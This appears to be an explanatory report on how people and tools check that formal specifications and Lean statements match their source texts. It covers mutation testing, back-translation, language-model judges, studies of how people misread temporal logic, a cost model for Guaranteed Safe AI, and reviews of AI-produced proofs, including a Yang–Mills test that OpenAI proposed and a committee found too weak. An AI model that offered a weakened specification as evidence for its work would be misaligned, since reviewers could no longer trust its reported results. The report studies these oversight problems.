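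They then applied their methods to six real systems that their developers had already verified. In QBFT, a protocol that lets computers on a blockchain agree even if some of them break its rules, they found three errors that largely cancelled each other out. One wrongly prevented a rule-breaking computer from forwarding certain signatures. The other two let computers send signatures they had never received. When the researchers corrected the first error, the safety proof for the whole protocol failed, and they constructed a case that violated safety.

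Some consequences are so general that a program can look for them without knowing what the software is for. For example, a method's output should usually depend on its input. IronSpec's automatic checker looks for specifications that ignore some or all of the input or output, and it led the researchers to five of the ten errors they found. Two of these were in an encryption library from Amazon Web Services. The specification allowed the encryption method to return a single zero byte for any message. The code did encrypt messages, but the proof would not have protected users against a faulty update.

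A failed proof may also point to a mistake in the source text. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that helps researchers formalize their own papers. In a paper on neural causal models, the system proved 20 of 29 results but refuted two others that its authors could not repair without giving up the claim.

### Deliberately altering the specification

Programmers have long checked their tests by planting small errors, a technique called mutation testing. If a tester changes "at most 1,000" to "below 1,000" and every test still passes, no test checks the result at exactly 1,000. The tester can find this gap without knowing which version is right, but needs to know that to write the missing test.

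IronSpec uses the technique differently, by making the specification slightly stricter and checking whether the existing program still satisfies it. Suppose a specification says that eligible households receive at least 100 euros, and the program pays exactly 100. If IronSpec changes "at least" to "exactly", the proof still succeeds. The original specification therefore allowed payments above 100 euros, which the program never makes, and the developer has to decide whether this was intentional.

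This method finds specifications that are weaker than the program, but it misses errors that the specification and program share. For example, suppose both wrongly exclude a household with exactly 1,000 euros. If IronSpec changes the specification to include that household, the proof fails because the program still excludes it, and IronSpec discards the change.

Altered specifications led the researchers to two of the ten errors. One was in daisy-nfsd, a file server whose specification allowed a program that only returns error messages. The server's developers already knew of this weakness. Across all the specifications tested, 61 altered versions survived, and 13 of them were false alarms because the developers had intended the looser rule.

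Finding the daisy-nfsd error took one to two hours, most of which went into understanding the system. Writing a full set of test proofs for the largest systems took up to several days. The computing time can also be considerable. One run on 48 lines of the QBFT specification took 162 minutes on a cluster of 21 computers, because the computer must check the full proof again for each surviving change.

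The developers of the six systems confirmed all ten errors, and the developers of TrueSat, a program for solving logic problems, adopted a correction for two of them. More recent work applies similar checks to specifications that language models write. For example, SWE-Proof searches for wrong programs that still pass verification, which is the same idea as IronSpec's proof that a specification accepts a wrong answer.

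### Back-translation

In back-translation, a person or language model restates the formal statement in ordinary language without seeing the source text, and someone then compares the restatement with the source. This lets people who can't read the formal language check the translation. If the code for the household benefit is restated as "households with an income below 1,000 euros receive 100 euros", an official who knows the rule can spot the error. The same method can reveal a missing condition or an "or" that should be an "and".

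Back-translation works less well when a familiar symbol has an unfamiliar meaning. An accurate back-translation of Karazoupis's statement reads "p plus q minus n is zero", which nearly every reader would take to mean that p plus q equals n. The faulty statement about matrices becomes "closed under products and inverses", which is almost exactly the textbook's wording. A back-translation can expose such errors only if it also spells out the library's definitions, which makes it much longer.

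A language model can also hide an error by correcting it during back-translation. If the formal statement is a slightly wrong version of a famous theorem, the model may write out the usual version instead. The back-translation then matches the source text, although the code does not.

Some systems make the comparison easier by showing the original next to the code. *CausalSmith* (2026) lists the hypotheses of each Lean statement beside the English version and labels any that the paper does not mention. PaperFormalizer links each hypothesis to the matching assumption in the paper. The Lean code for its developers' own paper is about 26,000 lines long, but an author can confirm a theorem's assumptions without reading the proofs. Such displays are good at exposing extra hypotheses, but they are less likely to expose a wrong definition that looks right.

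### A language model as judge

A language model can also compare the source text directly with the code and grade the translation. It can grade thousands of translations that have no reference version, and can in principle detect any kind of divergence.

In *Beyond Compilation*, each judge graded translations from 0 to 10:

- 0: unrelated to the textbook's statement
- 1–3: does not compile or is clearly wrong
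- 4–6: has a materially different meaning, for example because a key hypothesis is missing
- 7–8: mostly matches but has a noticeable discrepancy
- 9: has only a tiny discrepancy
- 10: matches

A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9. The earlier study used the same scale. Both compared the results with human judgement:

| Translations that people checked | Reviewers | Agreement with the judges |
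|---|---|---|
| 70 that the judges had accepted | One expert | 67 (96%) |
| All 67 of the agent's that compiled but that the judges had rejected | Three, without seeing the grades | 54 (81%) |
| 59 by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, both accepted and rejected | Three, without seeing the grades | 54 (92%) |
| 138 that the judges had accepted in the earlier study | One Lean expert, who could see the grades | 135 (98%) |

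The judges were more likely to reject a good translation than to accept a bad one. They accepted 131 of the agent's translations, of which about 6 were probably wrong, and rejected 13 that the reviewers considered faithful. The true share of faithful translations was therefore about 61 percent, slightly higher than the 57.7 percent the judges accepted but still far below the 87.2 percent that compiled.

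The human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. Two of the three who worked without seeing the grades co-wrote the study, and pairs of reviewers agreed on only 76 to 91 percent of Aristotle's translations. The three reviewers gave the faulty statement about matrices grades of 10, 5 and 2, while Gemini gave it a 10 and GPT-5.2 a 6.

The 87.2 and 57.7 percent figures also come from a model that newer ones have outperformed. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced code that compiled for 94.3 and 96.0 percent of the statements, and GPT-5.2 accepted each model's translations for 83.3 percent of the statements. When two newer models reviewed the 54 translations that compiled but GPT-5.2 had rejected, they found only 4 real translation errors.

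If a judge's error rate stays the same while translations improve, a smaller share of its rejections will be justified. Suppose it rejects 10 percent of faithful translations and accepts 10 percent of unfaithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, it rejects 270 of those and 70 faithful ones, so 79 percent of its rejections are justified. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of those and 99 faithful ones, so 8 percent are justified. People who check the rejected translations by hand would then spend most of their time on false alarms.

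The newer models' error rate remains unknown. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and one of the two models that reviewed the rejected ones was Opus 5.5, which had written some of them. The textbooks may also have been in the models' training data. But GPT-5.2 was clearly an inconsistent judge, because it gave different grades to the two translations in each of nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent.

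### HumanLean and its critics

HumanLean is meant to make AI-written Lean code easier to compare with the paper it formalizes. *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reports that Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich built it after finding mismatches between written and formal mathematics in material from OpenAI and Axiom and in 29 other AI-assisted proofs. In several cases, the code used a different method from the paper's. HumanLean adds the assumptions and outside results a proof relies on, so that readers can see them.

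The group used it to formalize nine papers on various topics, and human reviewers found no mismatches. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If 28 percent of the system's formalizations contained a mismatch, nine randomly chosen ones would still contain none about 5 percent of the time.

Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, agrees that mistakes in stating a problem are serious but doubts that another AI tool is the solution. He is less concerned about code that proves the right theorem by a different method, because Lean checks the proof whether or not people can read it. Vechev replies, in effect, that people have to be able to read the code because there are too few experts to check it as it is now.

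De Moura's second point is convincing for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but less convincing for a mathematician who wants to reuse part of the written argument, such as the Navier–Stokes lemma that Bastounis and colleagues examined. His first objection applies to any system that uses one language model to check another, unless a person or a proof checker can confirm the result.

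### Checks that share a mistake

Nearly all these methods depend on someone's reading of the source text. Suppose the encoder who misread the household benefit's income limit also designs the checks. The threshold test and the proofs will then succeed because they contain the same misreading. The back-translation reads "below 1,000 euros", which is what the encoder thinks the rule is. If the encoder changes the code to "at most 1,000", the test fails, which seems to confirm that the test is good.

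A second person or model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Across all the systems in *Beyond Compilation*, Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so requiring both models to accept a translation removed only 17. Zhang and colleagues warn that this agreement is not independent confirmation, because different language models tend to make the same errors.

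People can also share a mistake with the models. Both judges and two of three human reviewers accepted a translation about infinite series that used Mathlib's term HasSum. For real numbers, this term covers only series that converge absolutely, meaning they still converge if every minus sign becomes a plus. The textbook had not assumed absolute convergence, so the formal statement leaves out series such as 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which converges but not absolutely. A later check in Lean exposed the error because Lean used the library's definition of HasSum, not the meaning the readers had assumed.

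Lean could settle that question because the misunderstanding was about the formal language, but it can't correct a misreading of a statute. To correct a misreading, a project needs evidence from people who did not learn the rule from the people who encoded it, such as the Korean companies that reported their own status or the family in Washington that questioned a prisoner's release date.

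## Experiments on how well people read formal specifications

Many checks on a translation end with a person reading a formal statement and deciding whether it is right. The most detailed measurements of how well people do this come from studies of temporal logic, the notation of the pressure-alarm formula. Researchers often describe temporal logic as easy for people to interpret. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, none of which had tested it on people other than the authors.

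### How to read a temporal formula

A temporal formula describes a sequence of states, such as a robot's position at each step. Linear temporal logic (LTL) has four main operators:

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| G(x) | x always holds |
| F(x) | x holds at least once, now or later |
| X(x) | x holds in the next state |
| x U y | y eventually holds, and x holds until then |

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measurements and time limits. Suppose a robot wins a game if it reaches a goal within 30 steps and never comes within one square of an opponent. An encoder might write:

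G[0,30](distance > 1) ∧ F[0,30](at_goal)

In English, the formula means "at every step from 0 to 30, the distance to the nearest opponent is more than 1, and at some step from 0 to 30, the robot is at the goal." Every route that satisfies it wins. If the encoder writes 20 instead of 30 in the first half of the formula, the robot can run into an opponent at step 22, reach the goal at step 25 and still satisfy the formula. The mistake is easy to miss because many other routes that satisfy the faulty formula win.

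### Judging plans for capture the flag

Siu and colleagues asked 62 adults to look for this kind of mistake. Most were volunteers from the general public, and 13 rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. Each participant saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case had a starting position and an STL specification that the blue team's plans had to satisfy. To win, blue had to bring a flag home without running into the red players, who did not move.

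Participants chose among three answers. The specification was valid if every plan that satisfied it won, and invalid if any such plan lost or if no plan could satisfy it. The researchers explained the notation beforehand, gave practice questions with feedback, and paid extra for correct answers.

Mean accuracy was 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33 percent, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent, more than the average participant. The scoring was somewhat harsh, because participants who recognized a specification as invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit.

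Participants saw each specification in one of three formats: the raw formula, an indented English version of it, or a decision tree. They preferred the English version, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't have been the whole problem, and the result suggests that back-translating a formula into English may not help people understand it correctly. Longer and more deeply nested formulas did not produce significantly more errors either, although all of them were fairly short.

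Participants also tended to approve specifications. They gave more right answers than wrong ones on valid specifications, by 0.82 standard deviations, and more wrong answers than right ones on specifications that allowed blue to lose, by 1.12 standard deviations. Siu and colleagues report these effect sizes instead of separate percentages, but since half the cases were valid, the two accuracy rates must average about 45 percent. They could be, for example, 60 percent on valid specifications and 30 percent on invalid ones.

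One possible explanation is that people looked for a winning plan and stopped once they found one. People using that strategy would approve the robot formula with the wrong time limit. The strategy works badly for any specification that is too weak, because such a specification still permits everything its writers wanted.

Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with accuracy (about 0.28). The 13 participants who had it were very confident in their answers, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

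### Misreading single formulas

In the capture-the-flag task, participants had to both understand a formula and work out everything it allowed. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested only understanding. The project began after a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody in the audience pointed it out, though some of them knew the logic.

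The study ran in four rounds over two years. Ninety students in a logic course helped generate the questions. Another 57 students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud then answered refined versions. Most questions were about a panel with red, green and blue lights. Participants described formulas in English, wrote formulas for English sentences, and judged whether a sequence of lights satisfied a formula.

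The 57 students made errors in 23 percent of their descriptions of formulas, the researchers in 15 percent and the 11 students in 24 percent. When they wrote formulas, the error rates were 47, 28 and 47 percent. Reading was easier than writing, which offers some support for having people review specifications that others wrote. Still, the researchers described about one in seven formulas wrongly, even though the formulas fit on one line.

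Two misreadings were especially common:

- **"Until" without a promise.** In English, a tenant who may stay "until the owner sells" can stay forever if the owner never sells. In LTL, Red U Blue requires the blue light to come on at some point. About half of the 57 students, 9 of the 11 and two researchers missed this.
- **An imagined "always".** The formula Red → X(X(X(Red))) means that if the red light is on *now*, it will be on three steps from now. Many participants took it to mean that this happens *whenever* the red light is on. The formula has no G, so it applies only to the first state.

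A missing "always" was also the most common error when participants wrote formulas. In a benefits program, the same mistake could make a rule meant for every month apply only to the first. A reviewer who read the code as if the "always" were there would approve it.

The wording of a formal language can also mislead people. The students used a version of LTL that called the operator X "after", and some wrote it between two clauses, as in English. The language treated the space between the clauses as an implicit "and", so the formula ran but meant something else. The researchers renamed the operator "next_state", which seemed to help, and the board of the modeling language Alloy agreed to stop treating such spaces as "and".

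### Training

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, repeated the tests with new groups. The British students and the symposium group answered questions about a variant of LTL for sequences that end. The American students answered questions about ordinary LTL. These are the shares of wrong answers:

| Group | Judging one sequence | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
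|---|---|---|---|
| 22 British students, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 British students, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 people from a research symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 American students, before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 American students, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different numbers of questions, so small differences between rows mean little. Although the symposium was about this variant of temporal logic, its participants did no better than the British students. The participants may have been more rushed, since they initially had 15 minutes, while the students did the questions as homework.

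Training probably helps. In 2023, 92 percent of the British students' answers about ordinary LTL were correct after one lecture on it. The American students improved after their lecture even though the second set of questions was harder. But neither course had a control group. In a study that Siu and colleagues summarize, years of experience, rather than the kind of training, best predicted how accurately computer scientists interpreted Z, an older specification language. In another, students interpreted 89 percent of Z's symbols correctly but only 63 percent of its incomplete operations, so readers can understand the symbols and still misunderstand the specification.

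*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free website that gives people practice questions based on their own mistakes. By April 2025, about 254 users had answered 2,261 questions, 23 percent of them wrongly. The most common misconception was again an imagined or missing "always". The paper does not test whether users of the website learn more than other students.

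### Making reviewers show their work

Siu's group also tried to improve reviewers' accuracy. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) gave 55 people a simpler game, close to the robot example above, in which the only possible answers were "valid" and "invalid". Some participants had to support each answer by drawing routes that satisfied the specification, either three that won for "valid" or one that lost for "invalid". For some of these participants, a program also checked that each route satisfied the specification.

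| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The three groups did not differ significantly, but each had only 13 to 15 people after the researchers excluded those who gave up. By my calculation, the true effect of drawing routes with feedback could be anywhere from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 16. The experiment therefore does not rule out a useful benefit, but the extra work doubled the time participants spent.

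Overall accuracy was 65 percent, compared with 45 percent in the first experiment. Most of the difference may come from the number of possible answers, since guessing would give 50 percent in this experiment and 33 percent in the first. Participants beat guessing by 15 points in this experiment and by 12 in the first.

Participants' confidence again did not predict whether they were correct. The bias towards approval did not clearly reappear, since participants were not significantly worse on invalid specifications than on valid ones. Siu and colleagues had found signs of this bias in the data from *Little Tricky Logic*, where people had more trouble with sequences that violated a formula than with ones that satisfied it. There is reasonable evidence for the bias, but its size seems to depend on the task.

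The routes participants drew help explain why the exercise had so little effect. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They had understood the formula well enough to find winning routes, but approved it without finding a losing one. One participant used a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught.

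### Letting a computer choose the examples

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a tool that starts with several candidate formulas from a language model. PICK automatically finds a concrete sequence that one candidate allows and another forbids. The user says whether the sequence should be allowed, and PICK uses the answers to eliminate candidates.

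Consider the requirement that a red light is on in exactly one state, though not necessarily the first. Two candidates are:

A: F(Red ∧ X(G(¬Red)))

B: ¬Red U (Red ∧ X(G(¬Red)))

The symbol ¬ means "not". Candidate A is a mistake that participants in *Little Tricky Logic* made. It requires only that the red light goes on at some point and then stays off, so the light may also have been on earlier. The sequence "on, off, on, then off forever" satisfies A but violates B. A user who can't read either formula can still see that the light was on twice and reject A.

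In experiments, this worked significantly better than showing people the formulas themselves, and it also helped catch cases where every candidate was wrong. *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), reports that participants in the LTL study knew essentially nothing about the logic. They needed a median of 8 judgements to sort through three candidates and 13 to sort through nine. The result fits the earlier tests, in which every group made fewer errors with single sequences than with whole formulas.

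Like double encoding, the method cannot expose a misreading that all the candidates share. The user must also know the right answer for each example. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) consider labeled examples error-prone and instead have users choose among descriptions of a program's general behavior. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) combines the two approaches by having a person label sequences and answer questions in ordinary language.

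Experts may also benefit from examples. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) presents STL formulas for dangerous traffic situations. The researchers used a program that displays behavior a formula allows, and they found it useful despite their background in logic. This is their own impression, not the result of a controlled comparison.

### From robots to statutes and theorems

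Siu and colleagues do not apply their 45 percent figure to real reviews, and it would be a poor estimate for a lawyer who reads code beside a statute. Most of their participants had just learned the notation. They also had to predict what a team could do on a map, whereas a lawyer can compare the code with the text clause by clause. The description task in *Little Tricky Logic* is closer to a lawyer's review, although its participants had no source text to compare with. A source text could help reviewers notice a missing condition, but it could also lead them to misread the code as matching the statute they have just read.

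A mathematician who reads a familiar definition in Lean also knows from years of use what it implies. This helps less when the library's meaning differs from the usual one, as with the infinite series that two of three reviewers got wrong.

In the research on Z that Siu and colleagues summarize, trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification referred to real things. A lawyer reading code that implements a law may similarly assume that a variable called "household" has its legal definition, without checking how the program defines it.

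Like legal and financial review, the capture-the-flag task requires people to think about what a specification permits, and participants did worst at this. The people who approved Balancer's specification could have understood both properties about pool shares perfectly and still not have noticed that it let a trader take out too much. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who look for loopholes professionally and might do better.

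In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people rated specifications that two language models had written from food-safety law. The specifications were in Gherkin, a format that describes test scenarios in structured English. Participants called the specifications from one of the models, Llama, "fully clear" in 55 of 60 ratings. This shows that they found the text easy to read, but a specification with the wrong temperature limit can be just as clear as one with the right limit. Testing whether reviewers notice such errors would require planting some and counting how many they find.

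## The cost of reviewing a formal statement against the cost of reviewing the argument

People who often misread formal statements may still be useful reviewers if reading the proof instead would take years. Whether to rely on them depends on how much time they save and how much harm a missed error would do.

### The proposal in AI safety

The best-known version of the proposal in AI safety is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

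Suppose an AI system controls the valves in a chemical plant. A world model describes how the valve settings change the pressure, and the specification requires the pressure to stay below 10 bar. An engineer can understand that limit without knowing how the AI system works. But the engineer also has to check the world model, which could run to thousands of equations, because a proof based on a wrong model would not protect the plant.

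Interest in verification has grown since AI began to write so much code. Gavran (2026) argues in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that programmers understand less of the code that AI agents write, so they need some other assurance that it is correct. The agents also make verification faster.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, who leads the programming tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize a software toolkit, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but say that such a run does not yet establish that the code is correct. They think that because proofs are now easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells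 help with this, but their view is consistent with what happened at Balancer, where the proof held but the properties were too weak.

### A cost model

A reviewer who takes the formal route reads only the formal statement and leaves the proof to a computer. On the informal route, the reviewer reads the argument or program itself. The expected costs are:

formal route: c_s + d(1 − r)H

informal route: c_a + e(1 − q)H

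The first term is the time spent on review. The second is the expected harm from errors the reviewer misses, converted into hours so the two can be added.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| c_s | Time to review the statement | 5 hours |
| c_a | Time to review the argument | 200 hours |
| d | Chance that the statement is wrong | 0.2 |
| r | Chance that review catches a wrong statement | 0.45 |
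| e | Chance that the argument is wrong | 0.1 |
| q | Chance that review catches a wrong argument | 0.8 |
| H | Harm if an error gets through | varies |

The value of d is within the range that auditors found for mathematical benchmarks. The value of r is the average accuracy in the first capture-the-flag experiment. This is only a rough stand-in because it also counts correct answers about valid specifications.

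With these values, an error gets through 11 percent of the time on the formal route (0.2 × 0.55) and 2 percent of the time on the informal one (0.1 × 0.2). The formal route saves 195 hours of reading but adds 9 percentage points of risk. The two cost the same when

H = 195 / 0.09 ≈ 2,170 hours

which is a little more than one person works in a year. If a missed error would do 1,000 hours' worth of harm, the formal route costs 115 hours and the informal route 220. At 10,000 hours of harm, the formal route costs 1,105 hours and the informal route only 400.

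The proposal saves the same amount of time whatever is at stake, but the risk it adds matters more as the stakes rise. This weakens the case for the proposal, because people mostly want guarantees for systems that could do a great deal of harm.

Spending more time on the statement is an obvious remedy. If every reader takes 5 hours and catches 45 percent of wrong statements independently of the others, a few extra readers make a large difference:

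| Readers | Total hours | Chance that a wrong statement gets through | Formal route is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11.0% | up to H ≈ 2,170 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.1% | up to H ≈ 4,690 |
| 3 | 15 | 3.3% | up to H ≈ 13,900 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.8% | always |

Four readers of the formal statement would need only a tenth of the time it takes to review the argument, and would let fewer errors through. This estimate rests on the doubtful assumption that readers miss errors independently. If 15 percent of wrong statements contain a mistake that every reader misses, as nearly happened with the textbook statement about infinite series, then at least 3 percent of all statements (0.2 × 0.15) will be wrong and still pass review, however many people read them. Reviewing the informal argument would then still be the better choice when the harm from an error is large enough.

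The comparison also depends on how readable the argument is. AI-written arguments can be long and dense, so reviewers may catch fewer of the errors in them. If an argument had a 30 percent chance of containing an error (e = 0.3) and reviewers had only a 50 percent chance of catching it (q = 0.5), an error would get through 15 percent of the time. Having one person review the formal statement would then be better, however much harm an error would cause.

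The model leaves out the effort of writing the formal version and the small chance that the proof checker is faulty. It also treats the two kinds of review as alternatives, although a mathematician can read the statement closely and then look at only the most suspicious parts of the argument.

### What people gain from reading an argument

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the whole approach. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading its proof, criticizing it, generalizing it and using it in their own work. DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to OpenAI's 722 papers, which they call "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". They say that the papers use up limited human attention, and that solving a problem is worth little if nobody understands the solution.

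For someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, the shortage of attention is a reason to read the statement and skip the proof. But the model omits their other point, that mathematicians may learn something from reading the argument. At 1,000 hours of harm, the informal route loses 105 more hours than the formal one. If what mathematicians learn is worth more than 105 hours of their time, they should still read the argument.

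Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes a more personal version of this objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards that belief as basically an appeal to authority. People learn by trying to refute a claim. For example, anyone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon becomes convinced it can't be done. A Lean certificate doesn't give its reader that experience.

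Most mathematicians regularly cite theorems whose proofs they have never read, which is also an appeal to authority. A machine-checked proof is at least an authority that many people can test for themselves.

### How mathematicians certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof within a day of its release. They used four questions that Buzzard had posted on Xena the week before for anyone who hears that a proof "is checked in Lean".

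The zeta function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis states that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis, which takes only two lines of code.

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. Excluding 1 keeps that value from affecting the claim.

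Even a definition this short can contain a serious mistake. The code excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on with the condition `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)`, which means that s does not equal −2(n + 1) for any natural number n. Every complex number equals −2(n + 1) for some complex n, so if an encoder had written ℂ (the complex numbers) instead of ℕ (the natural numbers), the definition would exclude every s and the statement would be trivially true. Experts in Lean and number theory had checked the actual definition long before there was a proof.

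A reviewer must check that the code compiles. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library without errors and obtained the same exported proof. Compiling AI-generated code can require some care and a large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first isolated the code from the rest of his machine in case it deleted his files, and then the machine ran out of memory. He compiled the code after the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

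A theorem can have the right name but rest on an altered definition somewhere in 17 million lines of code. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools found that this statement exactly matches the theorem that Alpöge's library proves. Sutherland also confirmed that the library's copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one, and that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without the axiom check, a prover could add the Riemann hypothesis itself as an axiom and derive it in one line.

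Lean has had a bug that affected its ability to reject false proofs, so one program's approval might not be enough to show that the proof is valid. The community therefore ran several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of them have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. The checkers worked on an exported file that could not run code, so malicious instructions in the library could not have interfered.

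Only the first question requires someone to understand what the Riemann hypothesis means. Computers did nearly all the work on the other three. One of the checkers that Sutherland ran took 28 minutes, and another took just over three minutes. A person reading one line of the library every ten seconds would need about 47,000 hours to finish, or more than 20 working years. Sutherland published the files with instructions, so anyone whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the comparison and the checks.

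The statement takes little work to review because it is short, but the risk is low because of the earlier vetting. In the cost model, if d is below about 3.6 percent, the formal route is cheaper at any level of harm, even with a reviewer who catches only 45 percent of errors. The chance that a definition checked by many specialists is wrong is very probably below that threshold.

### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

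Few open problems have such a convenient statement. The Hodge conjecture is roughly that, for spaces defined by polynomial equations, certain features of their shape always come from smaller spaces defined the same way. Someone has submitted a formal version to Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. According to Buzzard, the statement alone depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, which does not yet define some of the concepts involved.

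A reviewer of Axiom's theorem about finite simple groups first has to find the roughly 5,600 lines of essential definitions. The file with the short final statement imports over 250,000 lines of code across more than 900 files.

Longer definitions take more time to review and are more likely to contain an error. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 lines an hour, and every 100 lines have a 1 percent chance of containing a mistake that changes the theorem. The review then takes 56 hours for the finite groups, with a 43 percent chance of at least one mistake (1 − 0.99⁵⁶), and 100 hours for the Hodge conjecture, with a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With the Hodge figures and the other values unchanged, the formal route has the lower total of review time and harm only until the harm reaches about 300 hours, compared with 2,170 hours for the short statement.

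A proof can reduce this risk, since a wrong definition of a finite group would usually make the classification false. Suppose nine mistakes in ten would make it false, and the system can prove any version that is true. Of 1,000 libraries like this one, 430 would contain a mistake, and in 387 of those the theorem would be false and have no proof. That leaves 613 with a proof, of which 43 are wrong. The proof has reduced the chance of a mistake from 43 percent to 7 percent without anyone reading a definition.

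The Hodge statement has no proof yet, so it gets no such support. But people can examine it before anyone has an interest in a particular answer. If Mathlib later adopts the missing definitions, the next reviewer will also have a much shorter statement to read.

The specifications in Guaranteed Safe AI would probably resemble these cases more than the Riemann hypothesis. The chemical plant's pressure limit fits on one line, but its meaning depends on the world model, and a library is unlikely to contain a vetted model of that particular plant.

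### The Yang–Mills theorem

Yang–Mills theory underlies physicists' description of the nuclear forces. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers one of its million-dollar Millennium Prizes for a proof that a quantum version of the theory exists and has a property called a mass gap. OpenAI gave a Lean proof of the existence part to a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross.

The committee spent much of its effort on the statement. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* on 3 November that they were checking whether the definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean version agreed with the informal one. Mathematicians complained that they could not see the proof. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve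 secrète* that the committee hoped to release the Lean version first, while 1,147 pages of other material would have to wait. Lausson (2026) reported in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the committee announced the Lean release on 9 November.

On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Proving that a theory with certain properties exists does not show which theory has been constructed if other theories have the same properties. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

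The outcome supports one half of the proposal. Douglas and colleagues say that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. Nobody had to follow the proof line by line to answer that question. But the review required some of the world's leading experts on the subject and took weeks. If each of the five spent only two full working weeks on it, that would be 400 hours, or 80 times the value of c_s in the illustration. A less expert reviewer might well have accepted the original theorem, which had a valid proof and was nearly right.

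The committee also had to consider matters that no formal statement covers, such as whether OpenAI had properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. It concluded that OpenAI had not.

After criticism of the delay, the committee released the rest of the material without waiting to assess it. It marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew about. It still thinks a short, fixed checking period before release is valuable, but wants the physics community to decide on the policy.

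### When the prover writes the statement

Alpöge could not weaken the Riemann hypothesis, because its formal statement was already in Mathlib. OpenAI had proposed the test for its own Yang–Mills theorem. This difference matters even if a prover is completely honest, because statements that are too weak are usually easier to prove and so are overrepresented among statements that have proofs.

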